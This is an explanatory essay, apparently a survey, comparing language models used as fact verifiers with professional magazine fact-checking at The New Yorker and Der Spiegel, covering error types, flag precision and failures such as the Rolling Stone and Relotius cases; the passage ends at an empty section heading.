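# Language models as fact verifiers, compared with professional fact-checking

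## Claims, evidence and the two errors a verifier can make

Fact verification means deciding whether a claim is true, or whether a source supports it. American magazines have employed people to do this since the 1920s, and computer scientists have been trying to automate it since the 2010s. Language models now do some of it too. One model writes a report, a second marks what looks wrong, and a person who has not checked the claims decides whether to rely on the result. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicted that documents will come with a checklist, with a row for the accuracy of the factual claims and a column each for Claude, Gemini and GPT. How far a reader can rely on a tick in that row depends on how often the checking model accepts a false claim, how often it flags a true one, and how many false claims the report contained before it was checked.

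The *generator* is the person or model that produced the text, and the *verifier* is the person, model or program that accepts or flags what the text says. A *claim* is a statement about the world that a reader can judge on its own. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define such a statement as a declarative sentence that makes sense once the reader knows the time it refers to. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" meets this definition, but "He was 25 years old" does not, because nobody can check it without knowing who "he" is. *Evidence* is information beyond the claim itself that bears on its truth, and the *verdict* is the verifier's decision. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2022), divide the job into picking out the claims that need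 checking, retrieving evidence, and reaching a verdict with a justification. In practice, someone must also combine the verdicts when several verifiers check the same claim, and decide what to do about a flag.

### Truth, support and existence

People often treat three questions about a claim as one: whether it is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether that source exists. The answers can differ for a single sentence. A Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and dates the album to November 1968, so it supports the claim about his age after a little arithmetic. If the writer had instead cited a real biography of Ringo Starr that doesn't mention Harrison's age, the claim would still be true and the source would exist, but the citation would be a *quotation error*, meaning that the source does not support what the writer cites it for. The claim would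 also still be true if the writer had cited a book that doesn't exist. A web page that misprinted the birth year as 1934 would support the false claim that Harrison was 34.

Rashkin and colleagues say that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately leave out truth, because it also depends on how good the source is. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for systems that never assess their own evidence. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) covers the still narrower question of existence. Its test has 2,526 bibliography entries, and a checker must decide whether each cited work exists and whether its authors, title and venue are right. A checker could get every entry right and never notice a quotation error,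 because the test doesn't require reading the cited work.

Verifiers can check a claim with or without a source. In a *reference-free check*, a model gives its verdict from memory. In a *grounded check*, it compares the claim with a source that someone supplied or that it retrieved itself. Grounding gives the model new information, but it also brings in any flaws in the source. Guo and colleagues note that most automated systems assume access to a trusted source such as Wikipedia and treat agreement with that source as truth.

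### Before and after publication

"Fact-checking" refers to two different jobs. *Pre-publication checking* began at TIME magazine in the 1920s, according to Silverman's *Verification and Fact Checking*. Checkers there had to confirm or refute every verifiable fact in an article before it ran. The New Yorker and Fortune soon had checkers too. *Post hoc fact-checking* judges a public statement after someone has made it. PolitiFact, which started in 2007, divides a politician's statement into claims, checks each separately, and uses original sources where it can.

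A magazine checker checks the facts in an article, including the dull ones. A post hoc fact-checker selects claims whose truth the public would want to know, and checking a single claim can take several hours or days. Claims selected this way are probably false far more often than the average sentence in a magazine draft. A model that checks a report before anyone relies on it has a job closer to the magazine checker's, but many of the datasets that Guo and colleagues list for testing automated verifiers come from post hoc fact-checking sites. Results on those datasets may therefore not predict how well a model would do on an ordinary report.

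### Missed errors and false alarms

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed error* is a false claim that the verifier accepts. A *false alarm* is a true claim, or a genuine citation, that it flags as wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of all errors that the verifier flags.

Research papers rarely use these words and instead use "false positive", which has opposite meanings in different papers. Some researchers count finding an error as a positive result, while others count passing an answer as one. For Kim and colleagues, a false positive is a genuine citation that the checker flags. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research in which one AI model attacks another's arguments, uses the term the same way. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues asked models to check answers to questions about medical images, and a false positive is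 a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, likewise use it for faulty computer programs that pass their tests.

| Source | "False positive" means | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | a genuine citation flagged as wrong | false alarm |
| *Theorist Toolbox* | a needless objection to an argument | false alarm |
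| Jin and colleagues | a wrong answer accepted as correct | missed error |
| Stroebl and colleagues | a faulty program that passes its tests | missed error |

Confusing the two errors can mislead readers badly, because studies use "false positive" for both. In the tests that Kim and colleagues ran in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false positive rate of 70%, meaning that it flagged 70% of the genuine citations. The six models that Jin and colleagues tested had an average false positive rate of 71%, meaning that they accepted an average of 71% of the wrong answers.

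Which error is worse depends on what happens after the verifier's verdict. *Theorist Toolbox* treats the missed error as more dangerous, because a verifier that fails to refute a claim in the attempts it made has not certified it. Stroebl and colleagues reach a similar view for systems that generate solutions until one passes. If the verifier rejects a good solution, the system just tries again, but if it passes a bad one, the search ends. False alarms are a much bigger problem when a person has to read every flag.

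### What a flag is worth

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and 10 of them are false. The verifier catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 true ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| True claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Of the 17 flags, 8 are right, so the *precision of flags* is 47%. The other 9 will waste the time of whoever reviews them. Of the 83 accepted claims, 2 are false, or 2.4%, compared with 10% of all claims before the check. Nothing distinguishes these 2 from the other accepted claims, and a second pass by the same verifier may well miss them again.

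The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the *base rate*, the share of claims that are false before any checking, *d* for the detection rate, and *a* for the share of true claims that the verifier wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision of flags} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + a\,(1-b)}$$

With *b* = 0.1, *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.1 this gives 0.08 / 0.17, the same 47%. The base rate has a large effect. If only 2% of claims are false, 1,000 claims include 20 false ones. The same verifier flags 16 of those and 98 of the 980 true claims, so only 16 of its 114 flags, about 14%, are right. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic rate of fabricated citations at a conference, and calculate that even the best independent checker in their main comparison would be right in about one flag in six.

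Of two verifiers checking the same claims, the one with the higher ratio of *d* (the share of errors it catches) to *a* (the share of true claims it flags) has the more precise flags, whatever the base rate of errors. A verifier that catches 40% of errors and flags 5% of true claims therefore has more precise flags than one that catches 90% and flags 30%, although it misses far more errors.

The calculation assumes that the detection rate stays the same when the base rate falls, but it may not. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired generators and verifiers of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families and found that a given verifier added less as the generator became more capable. They attribute this to a better model's errors being harder to detect. If the same is true of factual reports, a better generator makes fewer errors and the verifier catches a smaller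 share of them.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a verifier makes each kind of error. The verifier in the example gives the right verdict on 89 claims out of 100, while one that accepts every claim would get 90 right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is higher. The example's verifier scores minus one point on their measure, even though it found eight of the ten errors. *Balanced accuracy*, which averages the detection rate and the share of true claims accepted, is 85% for the example's verifier and 50% for the one that accepts everything. The two error rates and the base rate are more useful than either score for deciding whether to use a verifier.

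The costs still have to come in somewhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that reviews code at OpenAI, and they want each of its comments to be worth more than it costs. Write *p* for the precision of flags, *S* for what catching a real error saves, *V* for the cost of having a person look into a flag, and *F* for the damage that a false alarm does. The average value of a flag, which they try to make as large as possible, is then

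$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

Suppose catching a real error has a benefit of 10 units, investigating any flag subtracts 1, and a false alarm subtracts 1 more. At a base rate of 10%, the example's verifier has a net benefit of about 3.2 units per flag. At 2%, it has a net loss of about 0.5, and an editor would do better to switch it off. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many.

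### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for model verifiers rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A sudoku, for example, takes many trials to solve but little time to check. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay on OpenAI's safety research, extends the point to smartphones, sports and peer review. In the peer review example, reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours in total on a paper that took over 1,000 hours to write, yet two committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. Jin and colleagues observe that a proposed solution to an equation can be checked by substituting it back in. A factual claim can't be checked against itself in this way. If the generator wrote the wrong date because it never learned the right one, a verifier working from memory needs the knowledge that the generator lacked. *Asymmetry of verification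 and verifier’s law*, an essay mostly about how easy checking can be, acknowledges that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested how much models' accuracy improved on trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles when the models filtered their own answers. On trivia, four sizes of Qwen-2 gained less than one percentage point. On sudoku, the largest Qwen-2 model went from about 9% to about 26%, but the smaller ones gained almost nothing.

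Newer results for facts are more encouraging. In a 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. They also tested GPT 5.4 on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It could produce the score only half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Where the training data held too little about a fact, models could neither produce it nor recognise it. Models trained on a new answer to replace an old one often went on accepting both. A reference-free check therefore seems to add most for facts that a model can recognise but not reliably produce.

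Checking a claim against a supplied source, called a grounded check, is a different task from checking it without one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that any competition problem becomes trivial to check with the answer key, and a good source does the same for a factual claim. Somebody still has to find the source and judge whether to trust it, which is a large part of why professional fact-checking takes so long.

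### AI-assisted oversight

*AI-assisted oversight*, also called scalable or amplified oversight, means using AI models to help people judge or correct the work of other AI models. The motive, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), is that common training methods depend on people judging a model's outputs accurately, and this feedback may become unreliable as models surpass the people supervising them. Proposed remedies include models that criticise other models' work and debates between models. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes the basic arrangement for code, in which a second model points to possible bugs and a person judges whether each one is real. This is much easier for the person than finding the bugs unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) treats fact-checking AI outputs as a similar oversight problem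 that people already find hard.

The helper may have the same *blind spots* as the generator, which are kinds of error it reliably misses however often it is asked. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues check for this problem by comparing how often authors change their code after a comment. In late 2025, they did so after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but the comparison leaves out bugs the reviewer didn't comment on.

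## How a magazine checks an article before publication

Magazines give the checking to someone who had no part in writing the article. Borel, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) call this the magazine model in *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*. The checker goes through the article line by line and compares each claim with the writer's source material, sometimes interviewing people again or finding new sources. Borel and colleagues want the roles kept apart because a writer and editor who have spent months on a story may be too close to it or trust one of its sources too much. At most newspapers, writers check their own facts, and editors look for weak spots without verifying every line.

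The New Yorker has the best-known fact-checking department. The magazine's founding editor set it up after a 1927 profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay called her father a stevedore, when he was a schoolteacher, according to Fergus McIntosh, the department's current head (*Trust is a fragile plant*, 2025). His predecessor, Peter Canby, said in a 2002 lecture that checkers take a piece apart and put it back together (*Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*). They find many mistakes even when the writer knows the procedure well. The draft of Zach Helfand's history of the department, which the magazine published in September 2025, had 79 errors.

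### Underlining the facts and collecting the notes

The checker underlines every fact in the finished draft, including those inside quotations, and crosses out each one after verifying it. Alexandra Schwartz, a former checker, explained that most of the piece ends up underlined (panel introduced by Williams, 2020, in *How fact-checking and reporting mix*). Another former checker used coloured pencils, with one colour for passages from a key source, another for background facts and so on (Kelley, in *From Fact-Checking to Fiction*). A sentence based on several sources got several colours.

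Underlining is meant to catch errors that nobody would think to look for. When the novelist John le Carré wrote that his father ran for Parliament in 1950, the checker had to make sure it wasn't 1949 or 1951. Someone reading only for suspicious claims would have passed over the date. The German weekly Der Spiegel has written rules for this step, which are reprinted in Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking* (2010), the proceedings of a journalists' conference in Hamburg. Its checkers underline every checkable statement and use standard marks for right, wrong and impossible to establish. The last mark keeps a claim from passing merely because nobody found anything against it.

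The checker also collects the writer's material. Until the 1990s, New Yorker writers handed over books, clippings and telephone numbers but kept their notes. That changed after Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst whom Janet Malcolm had profiled in 1983, sued her and the magazine. He alleged that she had compressed, rearranged and invented quotations. A court cleared Malcolm in 1994, and the magazine then began to require writers' notes, tapes and transcripts.

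A checker who has the raw material can catch misquotations. Canby gives the example of a geological report used by John McPhee, a long-time New Yorker writer, which the checker reads to make sure that McPhee read it correctly. The material can also show how little evidence a vivid scene is based on. Jonathan Blitzer, another former checker on the 2020 panel, was shocked to find that writers had assembled some of his favourite scenes from a detail in a YouTube clip, a partial interview and a photograph of the street.

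Notes also protect the writer, because a source who regrets a remark may deny having made it, and without a record the checker might wrongly flag the quote as an error. But notes can be wrong. Nobody writes by hand as fast as people talk, so a notebook holds only a condensed version of what someone said. Canby adds that people often say the most important thing after the writer has put the notebook away. His checkers therefore normally use the notes and call the source as well.

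### Tracing a fact to someone who knows

For each underlined fact, the checker asks how the magazine knows it. McIntosh writes that the answer may be personal experience, a half-remembered book, a third-hand rumour or years of study, and that a source's value depends mostly on what information they had access to. The question is meant to catch errors that have spread by repetition, which comparing the draft with the writer's source would miss because both contain the error.

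At the Hamburg conference, Der Spiegel's checkers described checking a writer's claim, taken from a newspaper, that coffee was the world's second-biggest commodity market after oil. Klaus Falkenberg, who checked it, found 29 more articles in the magazine's archive that repeated the claim, none of which gave a source. Wikipedia had a narrower version, that coffee was the second most valuable product exported by developing countries, and cited a trade magazine article. That article cited three international bodies, so Falkenberg went to their figures. Raw coffee trade was worth $13.6 billion in 2007, behind wheat, soya, wine, maize and chicken among farm products. The narrower version had also stopped being true years earlier. Finally, he checked whether the claim held for trading on commodity exchanges, but coffee contracts ranked 18th there.

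After a 20-minute search, the fact-checker marked the claim false, and the magazine removed it from the article. A checker who counted agreeing articles would have accepted the claim because 29 articles repeated it, but they may all have copied the same article and added no evidence of their own.

McPhee's story of the incendiary balloon shows the same method applied to an event. In the Second World War, Japan sent bombs across the Pacific on balloons, and McPhee had heard secondhand that one hit the reactor that was making plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The story still circulates in that form, for example in Bellinger's *A Brief History of Japan's Less-Than-Effective Balloons of Death* (2009). Sara Lippincott, the checker on McPhee's article, looked for someone who had been there. Her calls to places including Brookhaven, Bethesda, La Jolla and Los Alamos led to a man in Florida who wasn't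 at home. According to Osborne's *Just the facts, ma’am*, she asked the police to find him minutes before press time, and he turned out to be at a shopping mall.

According to McPhee's essay about the episode, the man confirmed the story but said the balloon had struck a power line that supplied the reactor, not the reactor itself. Any number of people who had only heard the story could have agreed on the wrong version.

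Checkers cannot always reach the people with first-hand knowledge. When The New Yorker published a detailed account of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, its checkers could not speak to the commandos, whose identities were classified. Canby told the Columbia Journalism Review that people in several places had followed the raid as it happened, and that officials had debriefed the team at length afterwards. The checkers spoke to the writer's sources in the military and the White House, who could confirm a good deal, but an error in the debriefings might have reached all of them. The magazine would not say more about how it had checked the piece, so readers could not judge how serious that risk was.

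### Calling the people in the story

New Yorker checkers contact every person and organisation that an article mentions, quoted or not, unless there is a good reason not to. For a 17,000-word piece about an Iraqi police unit fighting to retake Mosul, two checkers called the 42 people in it, some of whom asked them to call back after the fighting (Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker’s chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017)). The calls can catch missing context, unfair accusations and misunderstandings in the reporter's notes. They also reduce legal risk, because a thorough, good-faith attempt to find the truth is a strong defence in an American libel case.

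The checker goes over the substance of a quotation with the person quoted but never reads it out. People who hear their own words often dislike how they sound and want to change them, even when the quotation is accurate. Subjects may correct facts but may not rewrite the interview. Borel and colleagues found that some publications let checkers read quotations to sources word for word, while at others a checker could be fired for doing so.

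A checker usually learns more from a source who disputes something than from one who says "Looks good". The source who approves may have listened carelessly, or may like the mistake. Suppose a source approves 95% of the true claims in an article and 80% of the false ones. If 10% of the claims were false before the call, 8.6% of the approved ones are still false, so the checker has learned very little from the approval. An objection gives the checker something to look into, such as a date, a document or another person who was present.

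The clearest example is a 30,000-word article about the Church of Scientology, an organisation known for suing its critics. One of the article's two checkers spent six months on it and compiled 938 questions. The church sent four lawyers and two publicists to an all-day meeting, and they brought 47 binders. Many of their answers were just "right" or "wrong", which Canby found of little use, but the representatives let slip enough to lead the checkers to new sources.

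Hostile sources have their own reasons for objecting, and some of their objections are unfounded. A Pentagon official once answered questions about a Seymour Hersh article on Iran by saying the magazine was about to commit "another act of journalistic fraud". Canby told the Hamburg conference that after letters like this, the checkers go back to make sure their sources are solid, and the magazine prints at least one strong denial. He compares the process to setting off controlled explosions, because it is better for people to react angrily before publication than after it.

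Checkers can also look for objections themselves. Emma Davis, a researcher at the American investigative newsroom Type Investigations, likes to look for everything that could disprove a claim, because so much material is available that a search for support could go on forever (Type Investigations' *The Backstory*).

### Settling the text

When the evidence contradicts the draft, the checker takes the problem to the writer and editor. They may correct the sentence, attribute it to someone, add a "perhaps" or cut it. Kelley recalls that just before a New Yorker story went to press, the checker, editor, writer and head copy editor went through it together page by page. A meeting like this can catch faults that checking facts one at a time can miss, such as a gap in the logic or an unfair selection of true statements. Canby says checkers took on more of this work in the 1990s, when articles began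 to arrive days before publication and editors no longer had time for it.

Errors can also enter when somebody changes a sentence after the checker has approved it. In one case described in a Columbia Journalism Review history of fact-checking, a Time checker asked the management writer Peter Drucker what kind of dog he had. Drucker, who owned a senile, half-blind and lame beagle, said it was a hunting dog. The checker wrote that down, and the writer of the profile changed it to a "ferocious German Shepherd". Der Spiegel guards against this by having its checkers review every correction and anything else that has changed since their first check.

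### Independence and the power to object

Checkers can object to a sentence, but they don't have the last word, and their influence varies between newsrooms. Type Investigations treats its checkers as equal partners of the writer and editor. Maha Ahmed, who runs its research team, says that in some other newsrooms checkers can only suggest changes and may never deal with the writer directly.

Hauke Janssen, then head of Der Spiegel's fact-checking department, gave figures for a single issue, taken from a student's thesis. The checkers proposed more than 1,150 changes because of over 550 errors and 400 inaccuracies, and the journalists refused one change in eight. If every refusal was a false alarm and every accepted change was right, the flags had a precision of about 88%. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a journalist may refuse a good correction or accept a needless one. The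 figures also leave out errors the checkers missed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Nor can the 79 errors in Helfand's draft.

Magazines disagree about how separate the checker has to be from the reporting. Canby distinguishes two American traditions. At Time and Newsweek, researchers helped reporters assemble their stories. New Yorker checkers normally receive a completed manuscript and try not to help with it earlier, partly because writers would ask for endless help. Der Spiegel combines the two jobs. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World’s Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) that its staff are roughly researchers from Monday to Wednesday and checkers on Thursday and Friday. He saw no conflict of interest so long as nobody checked their own writing, and thought it helped that staff had already chosen some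 of the sources, when they had time to choose well. He also said that staff and author work as a team during the research, but that their relationship becomes more adversarial during the check.

Pult's argument holds if the checker chose good sources, but a checker who chose a bad one is poorly placed to notice. The New Yorker's arrangement gives a fresh reader the chance to doubt that source, but it means doing some of the work twice. Der Spiegel's system has the separate advantage of specialist knowledge, because its staff work by subject. Its checker for medical stories was a former doctor. New Yorker checkers have to cover any subject, and McIntosh told the 2020 panel that learning about a subject very fast can lead to mistakes.

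Type Investigations also uses many of the same people for research and for checking. Its writers footnote their drafts so the checker can see the source given for each fact. The checker then looks at whether the source supports the fact and whether the writer's interpretation leaves out context. One or two sources may be enough for a minor detail, but a legally sensitive claim needs as many as the checker can find, and a lawyer advises on the risk. For example, if an article judges a person's professional qualifications, the checker may interview many experts in the field even though the article quotes only one or two. WIRED's checkers also work from line-by-line annotations and prefer primary sources, and the magazine reviews stories for legal and ethical problems.

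In all of these versions, the checker gets evidence that the finished article doesn't contain. This can include direct access to anonymous sources. Five or six people inside The New Yorker may know who such a source is, but Canby says that only the checkers speak to the source and cross-examine them.

### What the work costs

The New Yorker had eight checkers before 1992 and sixteen in 2010, and its checking department had thirty people in 2025, almost all full-time. Der Spiegel had the equivalent of about 80 full-time jobs in checking, research and archives in 2010, and Digiday's *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team* describes a team of similar size some years later. Few publications pay for checking on this scale. In a survey of 259 German newsrooms, only six had a department that checked articles for accuracy. Borel and colleagues surveyed outlets that cover science, most of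 them American, and found that 34% gave the work to designated checkers. Poynter (2012) named WIRED, Esquire and Vanity Fair among the magazines that still checked rigorously, but reported that Newsweek had dropped its checkers more than 15 years earlier.

The time needed to check a claim varies widely. Most facts are easy to check with the internet, McIntosh says, and few articles require as much work as the search for the balloon witness. But a report with 100 claims as hard to check as the one about coffee would take 33 hours. Type Investigations' checks can take weeks.

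Canby and a colleague once spent two months checking The New Yorker's excerpts from *A Bright Shining Lie*, Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War, which comes to about 700 hours of work at 40 hours a week each. At the average pay for checkers in 2018, which Borel and colleagues put at between $27.76 and $34.27 an hour, the check would cost about $19,000 to $24,000, although individual rates ran from $15 to $50, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Canby recalls that they found nothing to correct, and says the department would be a complete waste of time if every writer were like Sheehan. The base rate of errors was close to zero, but the magazine could only find that out by paying for the check.

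### Evidence that is not online

Sheehan's sources were sixteen years' worth of single sheets of paper, kept in 25 heavy filing cabinets at his house near Washington. He couldn't send them to New York, so the checkers went to his house and worked around his schedule, as he had insomnia and got up at three in the afternoon. Other evidence exists only in someone's memory or on their body. Kelley once confirmed the spelling of a tattoo on the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal over the phone, by having O'Neal's girlfriend take off his shirt. When Type Investigations checked an article by Rahsaan Thomas, who was in prison at the time, post would have taken weeks, so the checker read him each proposed change during short calls that couldn't be scheduled.

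Checkers also rely heavily on online research. Canby said in 2017 that his department couldn't keep up with its deadlines without the internet. A model with web access could have followed most of the coffee trail, which led through public web pages and statistics. It could not have obtained the Florida witness's recollections or the contents of Sheehan's cabinets unless someone had put them online or supplied them.

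The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes an AI tool that Der Spiegel has been developing. The tool does a first check of each factual statement in an article, gives it a confidence score, and flags the low-scoring ones for human checkers to investigate. If the checkers looked only at flagged statements, a false claim with a high score would be printed without a person checking it, whereas under the traditional procedure a checker would have underlined it and asked where it came from.

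## How human checking fails, and how often

A checker can follow every step of the procedure and still approve a false claim if the people who confirm it are wrong. Der Spiegel opened a report on a 2012 football tournament in Kabul with a scene from 1999, when the Taliban executed a woman on the pitch of the city's Ghazi stadium. The article said the tournament was held in the same stadium, but the matches took place in a neighbouring one about 750 metres away. The writer later said that everyone he dealt with in Kabul had called the whole complex "Ghazi". A checker who rang those people would probably have heard the same name.

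*Der Fall Relotius* (2019) is the final report of a three-person commission. Der Spiegel appointed the commission after discovering in late 2018 that Claas Relotius, one of its most admired reporters, had been making up large parts of his articles. The commission also collected cases in which other writers had got facts wrong or bent them, even though the magazine has by far the largest checking department in Germany.

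### Misunderstandings and copied errors

Sometimes the source is right and the writer misunderstands. In a cover story on the riots at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, Der Spiegel wrote that the mother of a demonstrator who had died at an earlier protest in Genoa watched the smoke from her hotel room near the main station. She was already back in Genoa by then, and her room had faced an inner courtyard. The magazine attributed the error to ambiguous statements she had made on the telephone. If a checker has only the writer's notes of such a call, the notes will match the article because both contain the misunderstanding.

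Writers also copy errors from other publications. In 2015, Relotius wrote about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a shell from the First World War as a vase for years. The core of the story was true, and he had exchanged emails with her and spoken to her briefly. But he took many details from British newspapers, including the claim that the shell was still live when she called the police. After the scandal, Rawlins told Der Spiegel that this was wrong and that his article had the same mistakes as the British ones. A checker comparing the article with the British coverage would have found plenty of support for the claim, but a call to Rawlins could have exposed the error.

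A reader spotted problems in the article with a simple Google search and emailed the editors within days. The commission found that the email reached the editor-in-chief and almost certainly the head of Relotius's section. Nobody asked the checkers to look into it, and the reader never got an answer.

### True facts in a false story

Line-by-line checking is poorly suited to finding what a writer has left out. One Der Spiegel reporter wrote about his search in the Brazilian jungle for a German who claimed to be the chief of an indigenous tribe. In the article, the search ends when he runs into the man by chance in a shopping centre. In fact, the reporter had already met him in a shopping centre on the first day, before the search began, but he left out that meeting and ended with a second one. Both meetings took place, so a checker could have confirmed each without noticing that the reporter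 hadn't really been searching for the man.

Some journalists thought limited invention was acceptable. Michael Schmuck, who used to run a journalism school in Berlin, told the commission that the school's course on reportage, the narrative journalism that Relotius wrote, included a session on whether reporters may cheat and invent. Most of the well-known reporters who came as guests said that a writer could, within limits, merge several people into one or squeeze a week into a day. In 1984, Alastair Reid, a long-serving staff writer at The New Yorker, admitted to The Wall Street Journal that he had used composite characters and scenes in his articles about Spain.

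### The friends Rolling Stone never called

In November 2014, Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", in which a University of Virginia student called Jackie described a gang rape at a fraternity house. Her account was soon discredited, and the magazine asked Columbia Journalism School to investigate. The report by Coronel, Coll and Kravitz came out in April 2015.

According to the report in the Columbia Journalism Review, the magazine's fact-checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, going through every detail of her experience. Jackie corrected her and described the scene vividly, and the checker came away with no doubts. But the corrections could only bring the article closer to Jackie's account, even if they seem better than a bare "yes", since someone who has invented a story can correct a retelling of it as readily as someone who lived through it.

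Checking Jackie's account required talking to other people, and the magazine didn't reach the most important ones. Jackie refused to name the lifeguard who she said had organised the attack. After tense exchanges between her and the reporter, Sabrina Erdely, the editors decided to publish without knowing his name or verifying that he existed.

The magazine also failed to contact three friends who had seen Jackie that night. The article attributed unflattering quotes to them and concealed that Jackie had supplied the quotes. In Columbia Journalism Review's *What was the single point of failure at Rolling Stone?* (2015), Steve Coll, the school's dean, called the failure to contact the friends the central one, because routine reporting would have prevented it. One of the friends would have contradicted something Jackie had recently told Erdely about him, and Coll thinks any professional reporter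 would have changed course after hearing that. Erdely's editor remembered asking whether she could find the friends, and Erdely said she wished someone had pushed her harder. Sheila Coronel, Coll's co-author, thought the most serious mistake was relying on one source for the whole story.

The checker was a junior employee without the final say, so Coronel and colleagues agreed not to name her. Her department's head, Coco McPherson, denied that the magazine's policies had failed and blamed decisions people made because of the story's subject (quoted in PressThink, 2015). Coll and Coronel disagreed. They wanted Rolling Stone to firmly expect reporters to put the full details of a story to the people in it, even if this delays publication or means losing a source.

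### Claas Relotius and his checker

Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for Der Spiegel and its website. Almost all turned out to be incorrect or completely falsified, according to *The Relotius Scandal* by Fehrle, a member of the commission. The magazine had around 50 people verifying articles at the time, most of them subject specialists. But the section Relotius wrote for had its own checker, who had come with it from a defunct sister magazine in 2001. He checked its stories on every country and subject, with only a part-time colleague to help.

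The rules made the checker's task harder because they required less verification for reportage than for news, especially for descriptions of places and social settings, which made up much of what Relotius invented. Relotius also steered the checker's attention. He would ask him to recheck some minor point, and tell him not to bother with another because it came from the local police. When something was contradictory or impossible to verify, Relotius said he had seen it himself or read it in a file.

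Other checkers noticed that their colleague's manuscripts had unusually few corrections and that he rarely asked the specialists for help. When the department rechecked the articles after the scandal, it found glaring mistakes that he had missed. The commission thought that these ordinary errors, taken together, might have led the magazine to judge Relotius differently if they had been caught. The department's managers concluded that very careful checking could have exposed the fabrications, but only if someone had first doubted Relotius's honesty.

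Juan Moreno, a freelancer, did doubt Relotius. In November 2018 the two were writing an article about migrants at the US border and a militia that hunted them. Moreno saw that the militiaman Relotius called Chris Jaeger had appeared in The New York Times as Chris Maloof. He sent his evidence to the checker in confidence. The checker called Moreno the next day and said that a checker's job was the normal verification of the text, and that beyond this he had to believe the author. The article appeared the day after that call.

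Moreno then emailed his suspicions to the head of the section, who forwarded the email to Relotius and asked for a written reply. This gave Relotius time to forge more evidence. Meanwhile, Moreno found Maloof and another militiaman in Arizona and filmed both saying they had never met Relotius. Relotius answered with an email from the second man's wife, which he had altered to make it seem to confirm the meeting. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become one of the magazine's editors-in-chief, found the email convincing enough to doubt the videos.

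Another forged message came from an address in the name of "Mike Morris", supposedly a third militiaman. Moreno had a friend create an almost identical address and send the newsroom an absurd message from it, to show how easily Relotius could have done the same. The deception ended when the magazine opened Relotius's work account and found that he had altered the wife's email. By then, the magazine had also printed a cover story that included passages by him from Kiribati, a Pacific nation he had never visited.

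The checker and the editors both accepted evidence that had come through Relotius, and they took their questions to him. Moreno went to the people in the story instead. Schuler reports in *Telling it like it is* that Moreno had also never met Relotius and had spoken to him on the phone only once, which Moreno thinks helped him see through the deception.

### Relying on someone else's check

The checking department's reputation also protected Relotius. In 2017, a crew from the magazine's television arm went to Iraq and found a boy he had described as a captured child bomber. The boy had a different name, was in a different prison and was probably not the brother of the other boy in the article. Relotius came to the editing room and explained away the differences. The crew did not pursue them further, partly because they assumed that the checkers had verified his article. At his request, the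 film's author changed the boy's name to the one in the article, so the film appeared to confirm the article independently.

Writers can also come to depend on the check. One of Der Spiegel's checkers told the commission that some editors worked sloppily and used the department to make badly researched stories printable. Coll, who had moved from newspapers to magazines, warned that a checking department can be "a false sedative", because reporters are tempted to leave problems for it to sort out. Rolling Stone's managing editor, Will Dana, had said almost the same thing.

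If writers take less care because a checker will read their work, they make more errors. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors, and a writer who used to make 10 errors in an article now makes 20. The printed article will have 4 errors instead of 2. That is still fewer than the 10 a careful writer would have printed without a checker, and the writer would have to make 50 errors before the printed article had that many.

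The commission proposed two random draws each week. In one, the checkers would examine an article much more thoroughly than usual, asking the writer for notes, photographs, recordings, and contact details for the interpreter, the driver and the people in the article. In the other, they would leave an article completely unchecked, so that every writer had to work as if nobody would catch their mistakes. Fehrle reports that the magazine later adopted stricter rules for documenting research and set up an office to follow up complaints. She thinks these rules, if people follow them, make another such case practically impossible.

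### Quotations that nobody said

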